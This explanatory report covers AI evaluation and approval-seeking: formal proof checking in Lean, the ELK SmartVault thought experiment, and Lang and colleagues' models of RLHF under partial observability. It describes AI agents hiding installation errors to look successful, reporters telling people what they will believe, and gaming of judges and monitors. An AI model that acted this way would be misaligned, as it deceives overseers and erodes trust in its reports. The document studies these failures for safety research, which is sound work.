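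Lean approves only a valid proof of the stated theorem, barring a fault in the checker. It has had at least one such fault, but a plausible argument that misses a case will normally fail. Getting approval can take more work than doing the mathematics well, because someone still has to translate a correct proof into code. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Only about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to Xena, and the company promised to release more as it obtained it. A judge that required Lean code would have rejected the rest regardless of their quality.

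OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that one sign error had broken the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, but that alone is weak evidence for formal checking. All three withdrawals came from one error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no code, so an error in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not have been in one without code. The stronger reason to trust formal checking is that it would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign.

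The checker can't determine whether the stated theorem is the one people meant. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but has a mistake. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and has no valid proof for the checker to approve. Other mistakes make approval trivial to get. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone left out the requirement that the two numbers be prime, a model could prove the statement by writing each even number as 1 plus the number before it.

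An expert would spot either mistake quickly, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and the Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The post treats the proof itself as the best evidence that the definitions are right. That makes sense if a wrong definition would usually make the theorem false, and so unprovable, but the proof is weaker evidence against a wrong definition that makes the theorem easier to prove. A model that writes both the definitions and the proof, and is rewarded whenever the checker accepts the proof, could stumble on such a definition.

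Sometimes the code proves a narrower result than the paper does. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper reports a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Xena reports no reason to expect the code to fail closer inspection. But a reader who learns only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the paper's main theorem.

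In a more recent release, the formal check also covered less than the papers claimed. In early December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers reporting counterexamples to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also shares the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to a separate build report, Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which would be enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also report that there are infinitely many. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accepted proof covers only one counterexample.

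### Knowing the truth and predicting the verdict

Knowing whether a proof is valid is enough to predict Lean's verdict, but it can be a poor guide to a fallible judge's. Suppose a model could identify exactly which of Kong and colleagues' 888 proofs were valid, and predicted that Claude Opus 4.8 would approve only those. Its predictions would be right for about 96% of the valid proofs but only 38% of the invalid ones, or about 67% of an equal mix. Always predicting approval, which requires no mathematics, would be right for about 79% of the same mix.

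Such a judge is easy to predict because it approves most of what it reviews, and a model could often get its approval without predicting anything. To do much better than 79%, a model would have to learn which flaws this judge misses. The studies of facts, mathematics and proofs did not test that skill, because they scored every model against the truth, not against another judge's verdicts. Experiments that train strong models on a weaker supervisor's labels come closer.

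## The SmartVault: reporting what is true or what a human would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault, the SmartVault, to ask whether training can get a model to report facts that its judges can't see. The vault holds a diamond and is full of sensors, locks and other machinery. Its owner finds the machinery too complicated to operate, so an AI system runs it while the owner watches through a camera. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate best.

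Some sequences of actions would put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, or swap the diamond for a fake. The predicted video would look perfect, and people would rate it highly. But a model that correctly predicts a normal-looking video after a theft must account for the picture or the fake somewhere in its calculations. The owner would like to ask whether the diamond is still there and get an answer that uses this information.

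The obvious approach is to add a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, such as those where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is easy to see on the video. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things that nobody watching can follow.

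### Two reporters that give the same answers

To see what such a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets to make inferences. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with rules for how likely each value is given the variables it depends on. Someone who observes a few of the variables can use the rules to infer the others. The predictor's variables may be very different from a person's. It might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad".

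The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports the matching human value. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that answer. If a robber has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there.

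In the training cases, people can tell what happened, so their beliefs are true. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and get the same score. Which one training produces must depend on something else, such as which is shorter to describe or faster to run.

In the tour problem, a model that could predict the verdict still had to find a tour. But the vault's judges compare the reporter's answer with one they already have in mind, so a reporter that predicts what they believe can give the answer they will approve. Getting approval is therefore no harder than predicting it, and the question is whether modeling the human is easier than translating the predictor's internal state into an answer.

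### When the labels contain mistakes

If a trick fools the people who label the training data, the simulator reproduces their mistake and scores better than the translator. This happens only when the simulator can predict the mistakes, since random mistakes give neither reporter an advantage.

The number of labeling mistakes training can tolerate depends on how strongly it otherwise favors the translator. Suppose training also penalizes complexity, and the translator's penalty is lower by the equivalent of ten wrong answers. Training then favors the translator as long as fewer than ten labels contain predictable mistakes. That limit is one label in 1,000 for a set of 10,000, but one in 100 million for a set of a billion.

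Christiano and colleagues think that even an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care. They suggest counting an answer as wrong only when it is clearly worse than some alternative, and training an AI critic to point out how a labeler might be mistaken, so that people can leave out doubtful cases. Developers could also recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter. The judges developers use today make far more mistakes, which could easily lead ordinary training to favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues focus on error-free labels because they consider that the harder problem. A method that favored the translator on perfect labels would also tolerate a few mistakes.

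Better-informed labels rule out some reporters that output what a human would believe, but not all of them. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label what really happened. Suppose there are a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator uses one, and the observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong. But a reporter that reasons as carefully as possible with human concepts would check all hundred and match the operator's label. It would fail only on an attack that depends on something people don't know, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. AI assistants could teach people more, but such attacks would remain possible unless people could learn everything relevant that the predictor has learned.

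### Which is shorter to describe

Developers can make training favor simple models, for example by penalizing large weights or stopping early. At first sight this should favor the translator, because the simulator has to contain a model of how people think the world works, including how all their concepts relate. The translator needs only a rule for finding each concept in the predictor's state. If the reporter only has to answer questions about diamonds, the translator needs rules for just a few concepts, while the simulator still needs most of the human model.

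However, the human model has a fixed size, while the translation rules get longer as the predictor's way of representing the world becomes less like the human one. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. This is fairly easy to answer if the predictor represents the room as solid objects. The rule for recognizing a person gets longer with each step from objects to molecules, then atoms, then fields.

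Suppose the human model takes a billion numbers to specify, and the translation rules take a thousandth as many numbers as the predictor. With a predictor of 10 billion numbers, the translator needs only 10 million and is a hundred times shorter than the simulator. With a predictor of a trillion, they are equally long. With a predictor of 100 trillion, the translator is a hundred times longer, though still only a thousandth the size of the predictor. Nobody knows the real figures, but if the translation keeps growing, it eventually becomes longer than any fixed human model.

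Christiano and colleagues give an example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. Their predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects that sit still, flicker or move. To recognize an object, the translator has to store its exact pattern of cells, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator has to store only how the objects behave, and Christiano and colleagues expect its length to grow more slowly, which would make the translator longer than the simulator if the objects are large enough.

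The simulator could be shorter still if the predictor already contains a model of people that the reporter can reuse. Christiano and colleagues set this possibility aside because their counterexample works without it. It probably matters more for language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing. But the same training may also lead language models to use many human concepts, which would shorten the translation too.

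One proposed remedy is to penalize reporters that work with many predictors. A translator works only with the predictor it was written for and would produce gibberish if attached to another, while a simulator would work with any predictor that represents videos in the same way. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few details of the predictor and giving nonsense answers if they didn't match. The check adds little length if the predictor is simple to describe, as the Game of Life is with any number of cells.

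### Which takes less computation

To answer even one question, the simulator has to infer a full account of what happened from the video, whereas the translator can look up the relevant part of what the predictor has already computed. A penalty on computation might therefore favor the translator.

Looking things up also takes more computation as the predictor grows. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables and the answer depends on many of them, reading them all takes a lot of work. But unlike its description length, the computation the simulator needs isn't fixed, because inferring causes from evidence can be extremely hard. The predictor has to do much of this inference anyway to predict the video, and the translator can reuse the results. This advantage might grow with the predictor.

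The counterexample is that human-style inference may take little computation on the training data. Some inferences are practically impossible, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, but the translator would fail on these too, since the predictor couldn't make them either. The data would favor the translator only if it included cases where people know the right answer, inferring it from the video takes a lot of computation, the predictor has already done that work, and the simulator has no shortcut that takes less computation.

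Christiano and colleagues say they can't rule out such a data set, and they consider this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones. They would also accept a result in which the fastest reporter merely had to contain a translator, because developers might be able to extract that part and use it alone.

### Which can answer first

Another possible penalty would count all the computation needed to reach a reporter's answer, including the predictor's. This could favor the translator if the predictor simulates events in order. Suppose a robber puts up a screen that shows the diamond, takes the real one and leaves. Much later the screen tears, and people watching the video realize what happened. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has simulated the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches the end of the video, because what a person would conclude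 depends on whether the screen tears.

What people will believe can also be settled before what is true. In Christiano and colleagues' counterexample, a very competent robber first tampers with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect it. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the theft may or may not happen. A reporter that answers with what people will believe can answer at this point, while the translator has to wait until it is settled whether the diamond is stolen.

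This penalty favors a hybrid reporter that looks for a convincing argument either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is safe, and answers as soon as it finds one. On error-free training data, this shortcut never produces a wrong answer, because people's beliefs in those cases are true. Training will select the hybrid even if it saves time in only a few cases. When the competent robber arrives, the hybrid reports that the diamond is safe before the predictor has determined whether the robber will take it.

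This hybrid might answer most questions by honestly translating the information in the predictor, and predict what a human would believe only when that is quicker. Approval-seeking could therefore appear as a shortcut within a model that does most of the task properly.

### Comparing answers across cases

People who can't tell whether one answer is true may still notice that many answers are inconsistent with each other. For example, suppose two videos and the actions behind them are nearly identical, but tampering is visible in only one. If the reporter describes tampering only in that video, the reporter may be a human simulator.

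Some patterns are less obvious. Suppose the vault's AI sometimes reads the same memory location repeatedly. People see nothing special in this, but the predictor has learned that it often corrupts the camera. When the AI does this, there is a 49% chance of tampering that makes the diamond look safe and, independently, a 1% chance that the AI really stops the robber. People would put both chances at 1%.

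The diamond will look safe in about half of these cases. Someone who sees it looking safe will think it about equally likely that the AI stopped the robber or that something tampered with the camera. They will hardly ever think both happened, since either one is enough to explain the video. The simulator therefore reports tampering in about a quarter of all cases and a safe diamond in another quarter, but almost never reports both. If the two reports were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The translator reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, which is what independence predicts. Training could penalize the simulator for reporting both much less often than independence predicts.

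This kind of check might make honesty the easiest strategy for the reporter. When police question two suspects separately, the suspects have more trouble agreeing on a false story because neither knows what the other has been asked. Similarly, false answers are harder to keep consistent when the reporter has no information about which other cases people will compare them with.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the reporter could learn to look consistent by starting with the answers a person would give and then adjusting them to remove suspicious patterns. They suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. To adjust its answers in the right direction, the reporter has to identify where human expectations are wrong, but it might not need to run the predictor many times to do so. A model only twice as big as the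 human one might catch enough of the errors, while using very little computation compared with a predictor a trillion times bigger. Christiano and colleagues consider this reply far from conclusive and think that some consistency check may give the translator a large advantage.

### What a counterexample establishes

Christiano and colleagues present their research as a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other tries to describe a plausible situation where it fails. One such situation is enough to reject the method, however unlikely. They chose this standard because they want methods that will still work for systems much more capable than people. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find, and that answering by translation may well be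 the more natural outcome.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports on a contest for better methods of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which attracted 197 proposals. One group of proposals would penalize sudden changes in a reporter's answers. Suppose a robber repeats the same theft, raising the screen faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in almost the same way, but the simulator reports a theft on the ninth and none on the tenth, so the penalty would count against the simulator. This approach could fail if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would change the predictor's state only slightly but greatly change what it represents, so a good translator's answers would also change suddenly.

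Other entrants proposed starting with a predictor so simple that translation is the easiest way to answer, and then enlarging it gradually. Updating the translator a little at each stage might always be easier than switching to a simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers share the underlying hope that a model trained to be honest early will stay honest. The proposal fails if the predictor develops a completely new way of making predictions. The old translation rules would not cover the new method, so simulating a human may be easier than writing new rules. The result could be a reporter that translates some of the predictor's knowledge and simulates a human for the rest.

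Each of these counterexamples depends on a different assumption about how the predictor works. In the worst case, none of the methods is safe, but a real predictor might satisfy few of the assumptions. The argument is a reason for developers not to assume that answers will be honest, but a much weaker reason to expect dishonest ones.

### Does the simulator have to think about people?

The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* objects that "predict what humans think" looks simple only because it takes few words to say. A model that follows this rule still has to learn to reason like a person. It can then use that reasoning to answer the question directly, without the extra step of predicting someone's opinion. The post argues that a model trained on error-free labels would more likely learn to work out the answer for itself.

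According to the post, the real danger is any reporter that works out answers from the video without using the predictor's information. The human simulator is one example, but a reporter could also do this with its own concepts. Either kind would answer the training questions correctly but fail when a question required the predictor's better information, because it would lack that information even if its goal were to answer correctly.

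If this is right, the comparisons of length and computation give little support to the idea that training favors approval-seeking, because they compare reasoning afresh with translating existing knowledge. A model can reason afresh without considering what anyone will approve. Such a reporter and a simulator would both tell the owner that the missing diamond is safe, but only the simulator would do so because it expects people to believe it.

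The post accepts that this changes when the labels contain human biases. A reporter that reasons for itself might share some of those biases by accident, but to match the rest it has to learn how the labelers go wrong, which makes the extra step of predicting their opinion worthwhile. Predicting what people will believe also saves the hybrid reporter time in the case of the competent robber. The thought experiment therefore supports approval-seeking most directly where labelers make predictable mistakes or where their beliefs are settled before the facts are.

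### Later theory and experiments

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized part of this argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They replace the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which always gives the answer the judge considers most likely. They call an agent robustly capable if it gets the highest possible expected reward however circumstances change. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the judge makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. The result follows closely from the definitions, because the reward goes to answers that match the judge's best guess.

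Theorem 5.2 covers judges who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not favor any robustly capable agent over another, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to recognize correct code. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict the engineer's opinion, and it will then misjudge code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

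Neither theorem shows whether the simulator is easier to learn. The first assumes an agent that has already learned to predict every mistake that affects its reward, while a real model may learn the task and miss the rarer mistakes. The second assumes no preference for short or fast reporters. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which removes the translation problem that made honest reporting harder in the SmartVault. Their result supports Christiano and colleagues' conclusion that correct labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but it doesn't show that a dishonest one is likely.

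Researchers have recently trained language models to describe another model's internal activations in words, which is close to a reporter's job. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that the describing model may need training on the same kind of data as the model it describes. This suggests that it relies partly on its own knowledge rather than only reading the activations, much like the forum post's reporter that reasons for itself.

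Other studies have found that models explain their own internal states better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes this to architecture, since a model already works with its own representations, while an outside model first has to learn to interpret them. This suggests that a reporter built into the predictor would have less to translate. But Christiano and colleagues warn that such a reporter could also reuse the predictor's model of people, which would make it easier to simulate what a human would believe.

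If a reporter will model its judge anyway, developers could try to use that. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) told a model during training how fallible its judge was, then asked it to answer for a stricter judge than any it had seen. The 7-billion-parameter model had to decide whether a proposed answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how suggestible the judge was.

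| | Rate of accepting wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions of the judge | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with descriptions matched to the wrong judges | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures after training are averages over nine runs. With correct descriptions, the model learned to adapt to the judge in six runs and kept agreeing with wrong answers in the other three.

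The rewards help explain the difference. If the levels of suggestibility were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earned an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so the rewards gave a model that couldn't tell the judges apart little incentive to stop agreeing. With correct descriptions of the judges, the model could learn that rejecting wrong answers earned more reward from the less suggestible half, and then extend this to a judge who wasn't suggestible at all. So the model became more accurate by learning to predict what different judges reward.

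The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea among the contest entries, in which each training label would record how careful the judge had been. It worried that a reporter would learn how labels are produced at each level of care, and might then behave badly when asked about a level that no real judge could reach. Harris and colleagues tested a mild version of this, since their strictest judge was outside the training range but easy to imagine, and anyone can check a one-digit sum. Experiments that train strong models on a weaker supervisor's labels are closer to the SmartVault problem, because the model can have information that its judge lacks.

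## The software installer: what a judge who sees only the log rewards

The owner of the SmartVault sees only what the camera shows. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs software, and the judge also sees only part of what happens, a log of the messages that the agent's commands produce. The example is simple enough that we can calculate exactly when hiding a failure wins more approval than showing it.

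The agent must install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Installing the drivers always works, but installing CUDA works only with probability p. After installing the drivers, the agent can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with `2>/dev/null` added to the command, which discards error messages. A normal install records either a success or an error in the log. If error messages are discarded, a success still appears in the log, but a failure leaves the log the same as if the agent had stopped.

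The drivers are worth 1 point and CUDA is worth 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points, where r measures how much the user dislikes hidden errors.

### What the judge believes and what RLHF learns

Lang and colleagues describe each run as a sequence of states s, such as "drivers installed" followed by "CUDA failed, error hidden". The true return G(s) is the total reward for those states. The judge sees only the log o = O(s) and forms a belief B(s|o), the probability that the run was s given that log. The apparent return measures how good the run looks to the judge:

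G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum covers every run s′ that could have produced the same log, and weights each run's true return by how likely the judge thinks that run is.

Suppose the judge sees a log that doesn't mention CUDA, and let h be the probability the judge assigns to the agent having hidden a failure. The judge values the run at −4 − r if the agent hid a failure and at 1 if it didn't, so the run's expected value to the judge is 1 − h(5 + r).

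| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | Nothing | 1 | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Nothing | −4 − r | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| CUDA failed, error shown | An error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA installed, either way | A success | 11 | 11 |

In RLHF, the judge compares pairs of logs and picks the better one. Lang and colleagues assume that if one log's apparent return is higher by Δ, the judge picks it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where β > 0 measures how consistent the judge is. For example, with h = 0.5 and r = 1, a silent log looks worth −2 and a log with an error looks worth −4. If β is 1, the judge prefers the silent log 88% of the time.

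Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything, so the reward model gives a hidden failure the score that the judge gave a silent log. The difference between two logs' apparent returns can be calculated from how often the judge picks one over the other. With enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Training then favors the policy with the highest average apparent return, J_obs, instead of the one with the highest average true return, J.

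The judge in this model is more careful than most people, considering every explanation of the log and weighing them correctly by their stated probabilities. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect real judges to cause problems at least as bad. But the judge doesn't know the agent's policy. If the judge knew that the agent always hid errors, a silent log would mean a certain failure, and the apparent return would equal the true one. In general, J_obs equals J for a judge who knows the policy and reasons perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider that case unrealistic.

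### How suspicious the judge has to be

A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discards error messages, so only failures affect the choice between hiding and showing errors. A hidden failure looks worth 1 − h(5 + r), and a visible one looks worth −4. Hiding therefore wins more approval when

h < 5/(5 + r).

If the user dislikes a hidden failure only slightly more than a visible one, the judge has to be very suspicious to deter hiding. With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, with r = 5 it is 50%, and with r = 45 it is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on p, the chance of success.

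Suppose that p is 0.5, r is 1 and the judge's suspicion is 50%, which is below the threshold of 83%.

| Policy after installing the drivers | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 |
| Install CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks better by a full point, so RLHF selects it.

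Lang and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with eight possible runs, including some in which the agent tries to install CUDA without the drivers and always fails. They trained a reward model on all 28 pairs of runs, using a simulated judge's exact choice probabilities, and then computed the best policy for the learned rewards. As they varied the judge's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors, the best policy switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the values the formula predicts. This confirms the algebra but provides no evidence about how real judges or language models behave.

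A more suspicious judge doesn't always produce a better policy. If CUDA installs less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But stopping looks the same as a hidden failure, so a suspicious judge marks it down. Suppose p is 0.1, r is 1 and the judge's suspicion is 90%. Stopping is worth 1, but the judge values it at −4.4. Installing CUDA and showing errors is worth −2.5, and the judge values it correctly, so RLHF selects it even though the installation fails nine times in ten.

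Ordinary RLHF never selects stopping in this example, as long as CUDA has any chance of installing. Trying to install CUDA with errors hidden produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, so it looks better on average than stopping.

### Looking better than the work is, and paying to look good

A second example from Lang and colleagues shows more clearly how an agent can give up points to gain approval. The agent installs the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, and a failed installation loses 1. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a success leaves the log silent, just as skipping NumPy would. The agent can instead request a detailed log, which confirms a success but loses r points because the user doesn't want to read it. Let d be the judge's belief, on seeing a silent log, that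 NumPy installed quietly.

The table gives the average value of each option with p = 0.5 and r = 1, leaving out the points for Python.

| Option after installing Python | True value | Apparent value if d = 0.9 | Apparent value if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with a detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Skipping NumPy looks best to a trusting judge, while a doubtful judge prefers an installation with a detailed log, which the user doesn't want. The switch comes at d = 0.3. The default installation is the best option but never looks best, because its successes look like skipping and its failures look worse. The simulation matched these predictions except in four cases, where the policy chose the detailed log instead of skipping NumPy as predicted.

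Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by how they change the judge's errors. A policy's overestimation error, E⁺, is the average amount by which the judge overrates its runs, counting zero for any run that the judge doesn't overrate. Its underestimation error, E⁻, is the corresponding average for runs that the judge underrates. Compared with a reference policy:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher J_obs. It looks better partly because the judge overrates it more.
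- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower J. The judge underrates it less, but the work is worse.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who meets with an advisor for an hour each week. The student could describe the past week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning what to do next. Instead, the student describes the work in such detail that no time is left to plan. The advisor learns more about the student's work, but the meeting is less useful.

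Theorem 4.5 covers any task where the run completely determines what the judge sees. Suppose π* is an optimal policy that doesn't look best to the judge, and π_obs looks best but isn't optimal. Then π_obs, compared with π*, must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof starts from the identity J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻, which holds for any policy because the gap between apparent and true return is what the judge overrates minus what it underrates. The policy π_obs has a higher J_obs than π* and a lower J, so its gap must be larger. Either E⁺ is higher, and the policy shows deceptive inflation, or E⁻ is lower, and it shows overjustification. Skipping NumPy under a trusting judge shows both, since the judge overrates the skipped work and no longer underrates quiet successes.

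Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the judge's error in its favor grows by at least as much as the true return falls. In the CUDA example, hiding errors raises the judge's error in the agent's favor by 1.5 points and lowers the true return by 0.5, so hiding them looks better by 1 point, as in the earlier table. Li and colleagues propose training a monitor that reads the agent's whole record, with a separate checker to confirm its accusations. They prove that the agent has no incentive to deceive if the checker makes no mistakes and the expected penalty for deception exceeds the increase in the judge's error. Here their condition requires an expected penalty above 1.5 points, although anything above 1 would make showing errors the better choice.

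The theorem's definition of "deceptive" compares only outcomes, so it applies equally to an agent that reasons about the judge's suspicion and one that discards error messages out of habit. The theorem identifies policies that RLHF rewards too much, but it doesn't show that an agent following such a policy is approval-seeking.

### What feedback can't reveal

Ordinary RLHF assumes the judge saw everything, which is part of the problem. A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could correct for this by treating each verdict as a rating of what the judge thought had happened. Theorem 5.2 shows how much the developer could then learn.

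Let Γ be the rule that turns rewards for states into returns for runs, and let B be the rule that turns returns for runs into average returns for logs, using the judge's beliefs. Another return function G̃ would produce exactly the same verdicts as the true one, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ belongs to both the image of Γ and the kernel of B. Being in the image of Γ means that G′ could come from some assignment of rewards to states. Being in the kernel of B means that the judge's beliefs average G′ to zero for every log. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. No amount of feedback can remove it, because every return function that differs from G by a member of this set fits the verdicts equally well.

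In the CUDA example, the judge can see from the log that CUDA was installed but can't tell whether the agent had turned off error messages. The verdict therefore reveals only the average value of the two cases. If the judge considers them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each fits the feedback as well as 0 for a success with error messages on and 20 for a success with them off. A developer who inferred the rewards of 0 and 20 would train the agent to turn off error messages, despite having a perfect model of the judge.

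The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though the judge still can't distinguish a quiet success from skipped work, because other logs provide the missing information. Comparing a failed attempt before installing Python with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the value. Adding that amount to the value of a visible failure after installing Python gives the value of stopping after Python. The judge's verdict on the silent log then gives the value of a quiet success, as long as the judge isn't certain whether the work succeeded quietly or was skipped.

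Lang and colleagues ran four simulations with r = 1, once with ordinary RLHF and once with a version that knew the judge's beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief on seeing a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that knows the judge's beliefs | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Shows errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs and shows errors | Stops | Stops |
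| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skips NumPy | Uses default log | Uses default log |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Uses detailed log | Uses default log | Uses default log |

Knowing the judge's beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases. The researchers attribute the success in the second CUDA case to luck, because the feedback there was ambiguous too. They also construct an example where some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than ordinary RLHF. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns.

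Even approximate knowledge of these beliefs is hard to get, because nobody assigns a probability to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, such as "CUDA works" or "the agent hid an error". The true return is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by the degree to which it is present, while the apparent return uses the degree to which the judge believes it is present. This model also covers a judge who sees everything but can't assess it, such as someone who reads a whole proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

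Their Theorem 2.11 shows that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible run can be written as a weighted combination of the beliefs the judge forms from the available observations. This condition fails if, for example, every log makes the judge equally confident that the software works and that the agent was careful. The verdicts then reveal only the combined value of these two features. Adding a log that raises one belief but not the other would separate their values. Lang and Forré suggest using a language model's internal features to represent the judge's, but don't test this.

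### Counting what the judge can see

A simple count, offered as an illustration and not part of Lang and colleagues' theory, suggests why a verdict might be easier to learn than true quality. If n yes-or-no facts determine how good a piece of work is, and the judge's verdict depends only on the k facts that are visible, there are at most 2ᵏ cases for the verdict and up to 2ⁿ for true quality. If the judge sees 5 facts out of 20, a model could learn every verdict from 32 cases, while true quality could take about a million. The same happens on a smaller scale in the CUDA example, where eight possible runs produce only five different logs.

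The count gives only upper limits, and true quality may be much simpler than its limit. In the CUDA example, four numbers determine all eight true returns: 1 for the drivers, 10 for CUDA, −5 for a failure and −r for hiding one. The verdict has only five apparent returns, but describing them also takes four numbers, because the penalty from the judge's suspicion, h(5 + r), replaces r.

The argument also fails when the judge's reasoning is complicated. Like the human simulator in the SmartVault, a model that predicts the verdict has to consider everything the judge thinks might have happened, while the true return depends only on the run the model has observed. If the judge reads a long report, k is large, so 2ᵏ may be far too many cases to learn one by one.

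Besides, the count concerns only predicting the verdict. Predicting it may not help an agent win approval, as in the Hamiltonian cycle example. The agent in the CUDA example can't forge a success message, so it still has to install CUDA to get one.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study how an agent divides its effort when the judge scores only K of the N aspects of quality. They assume that the agent gives weight λ to the judge's scores and 1 − λ to true quality, so an unscored aspect keeps only a fraction 1 − λ of its true importance. They show that the agent puts less effort into unscored aspects than it should. Suppose that two aspects matter equally, the judge scores only one of them at its true importance, λ is 0.6, and quality grows with the square root of effort. The best split of effort is 50–50, but the agent puts 86% into the aspect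 that the judge scores.

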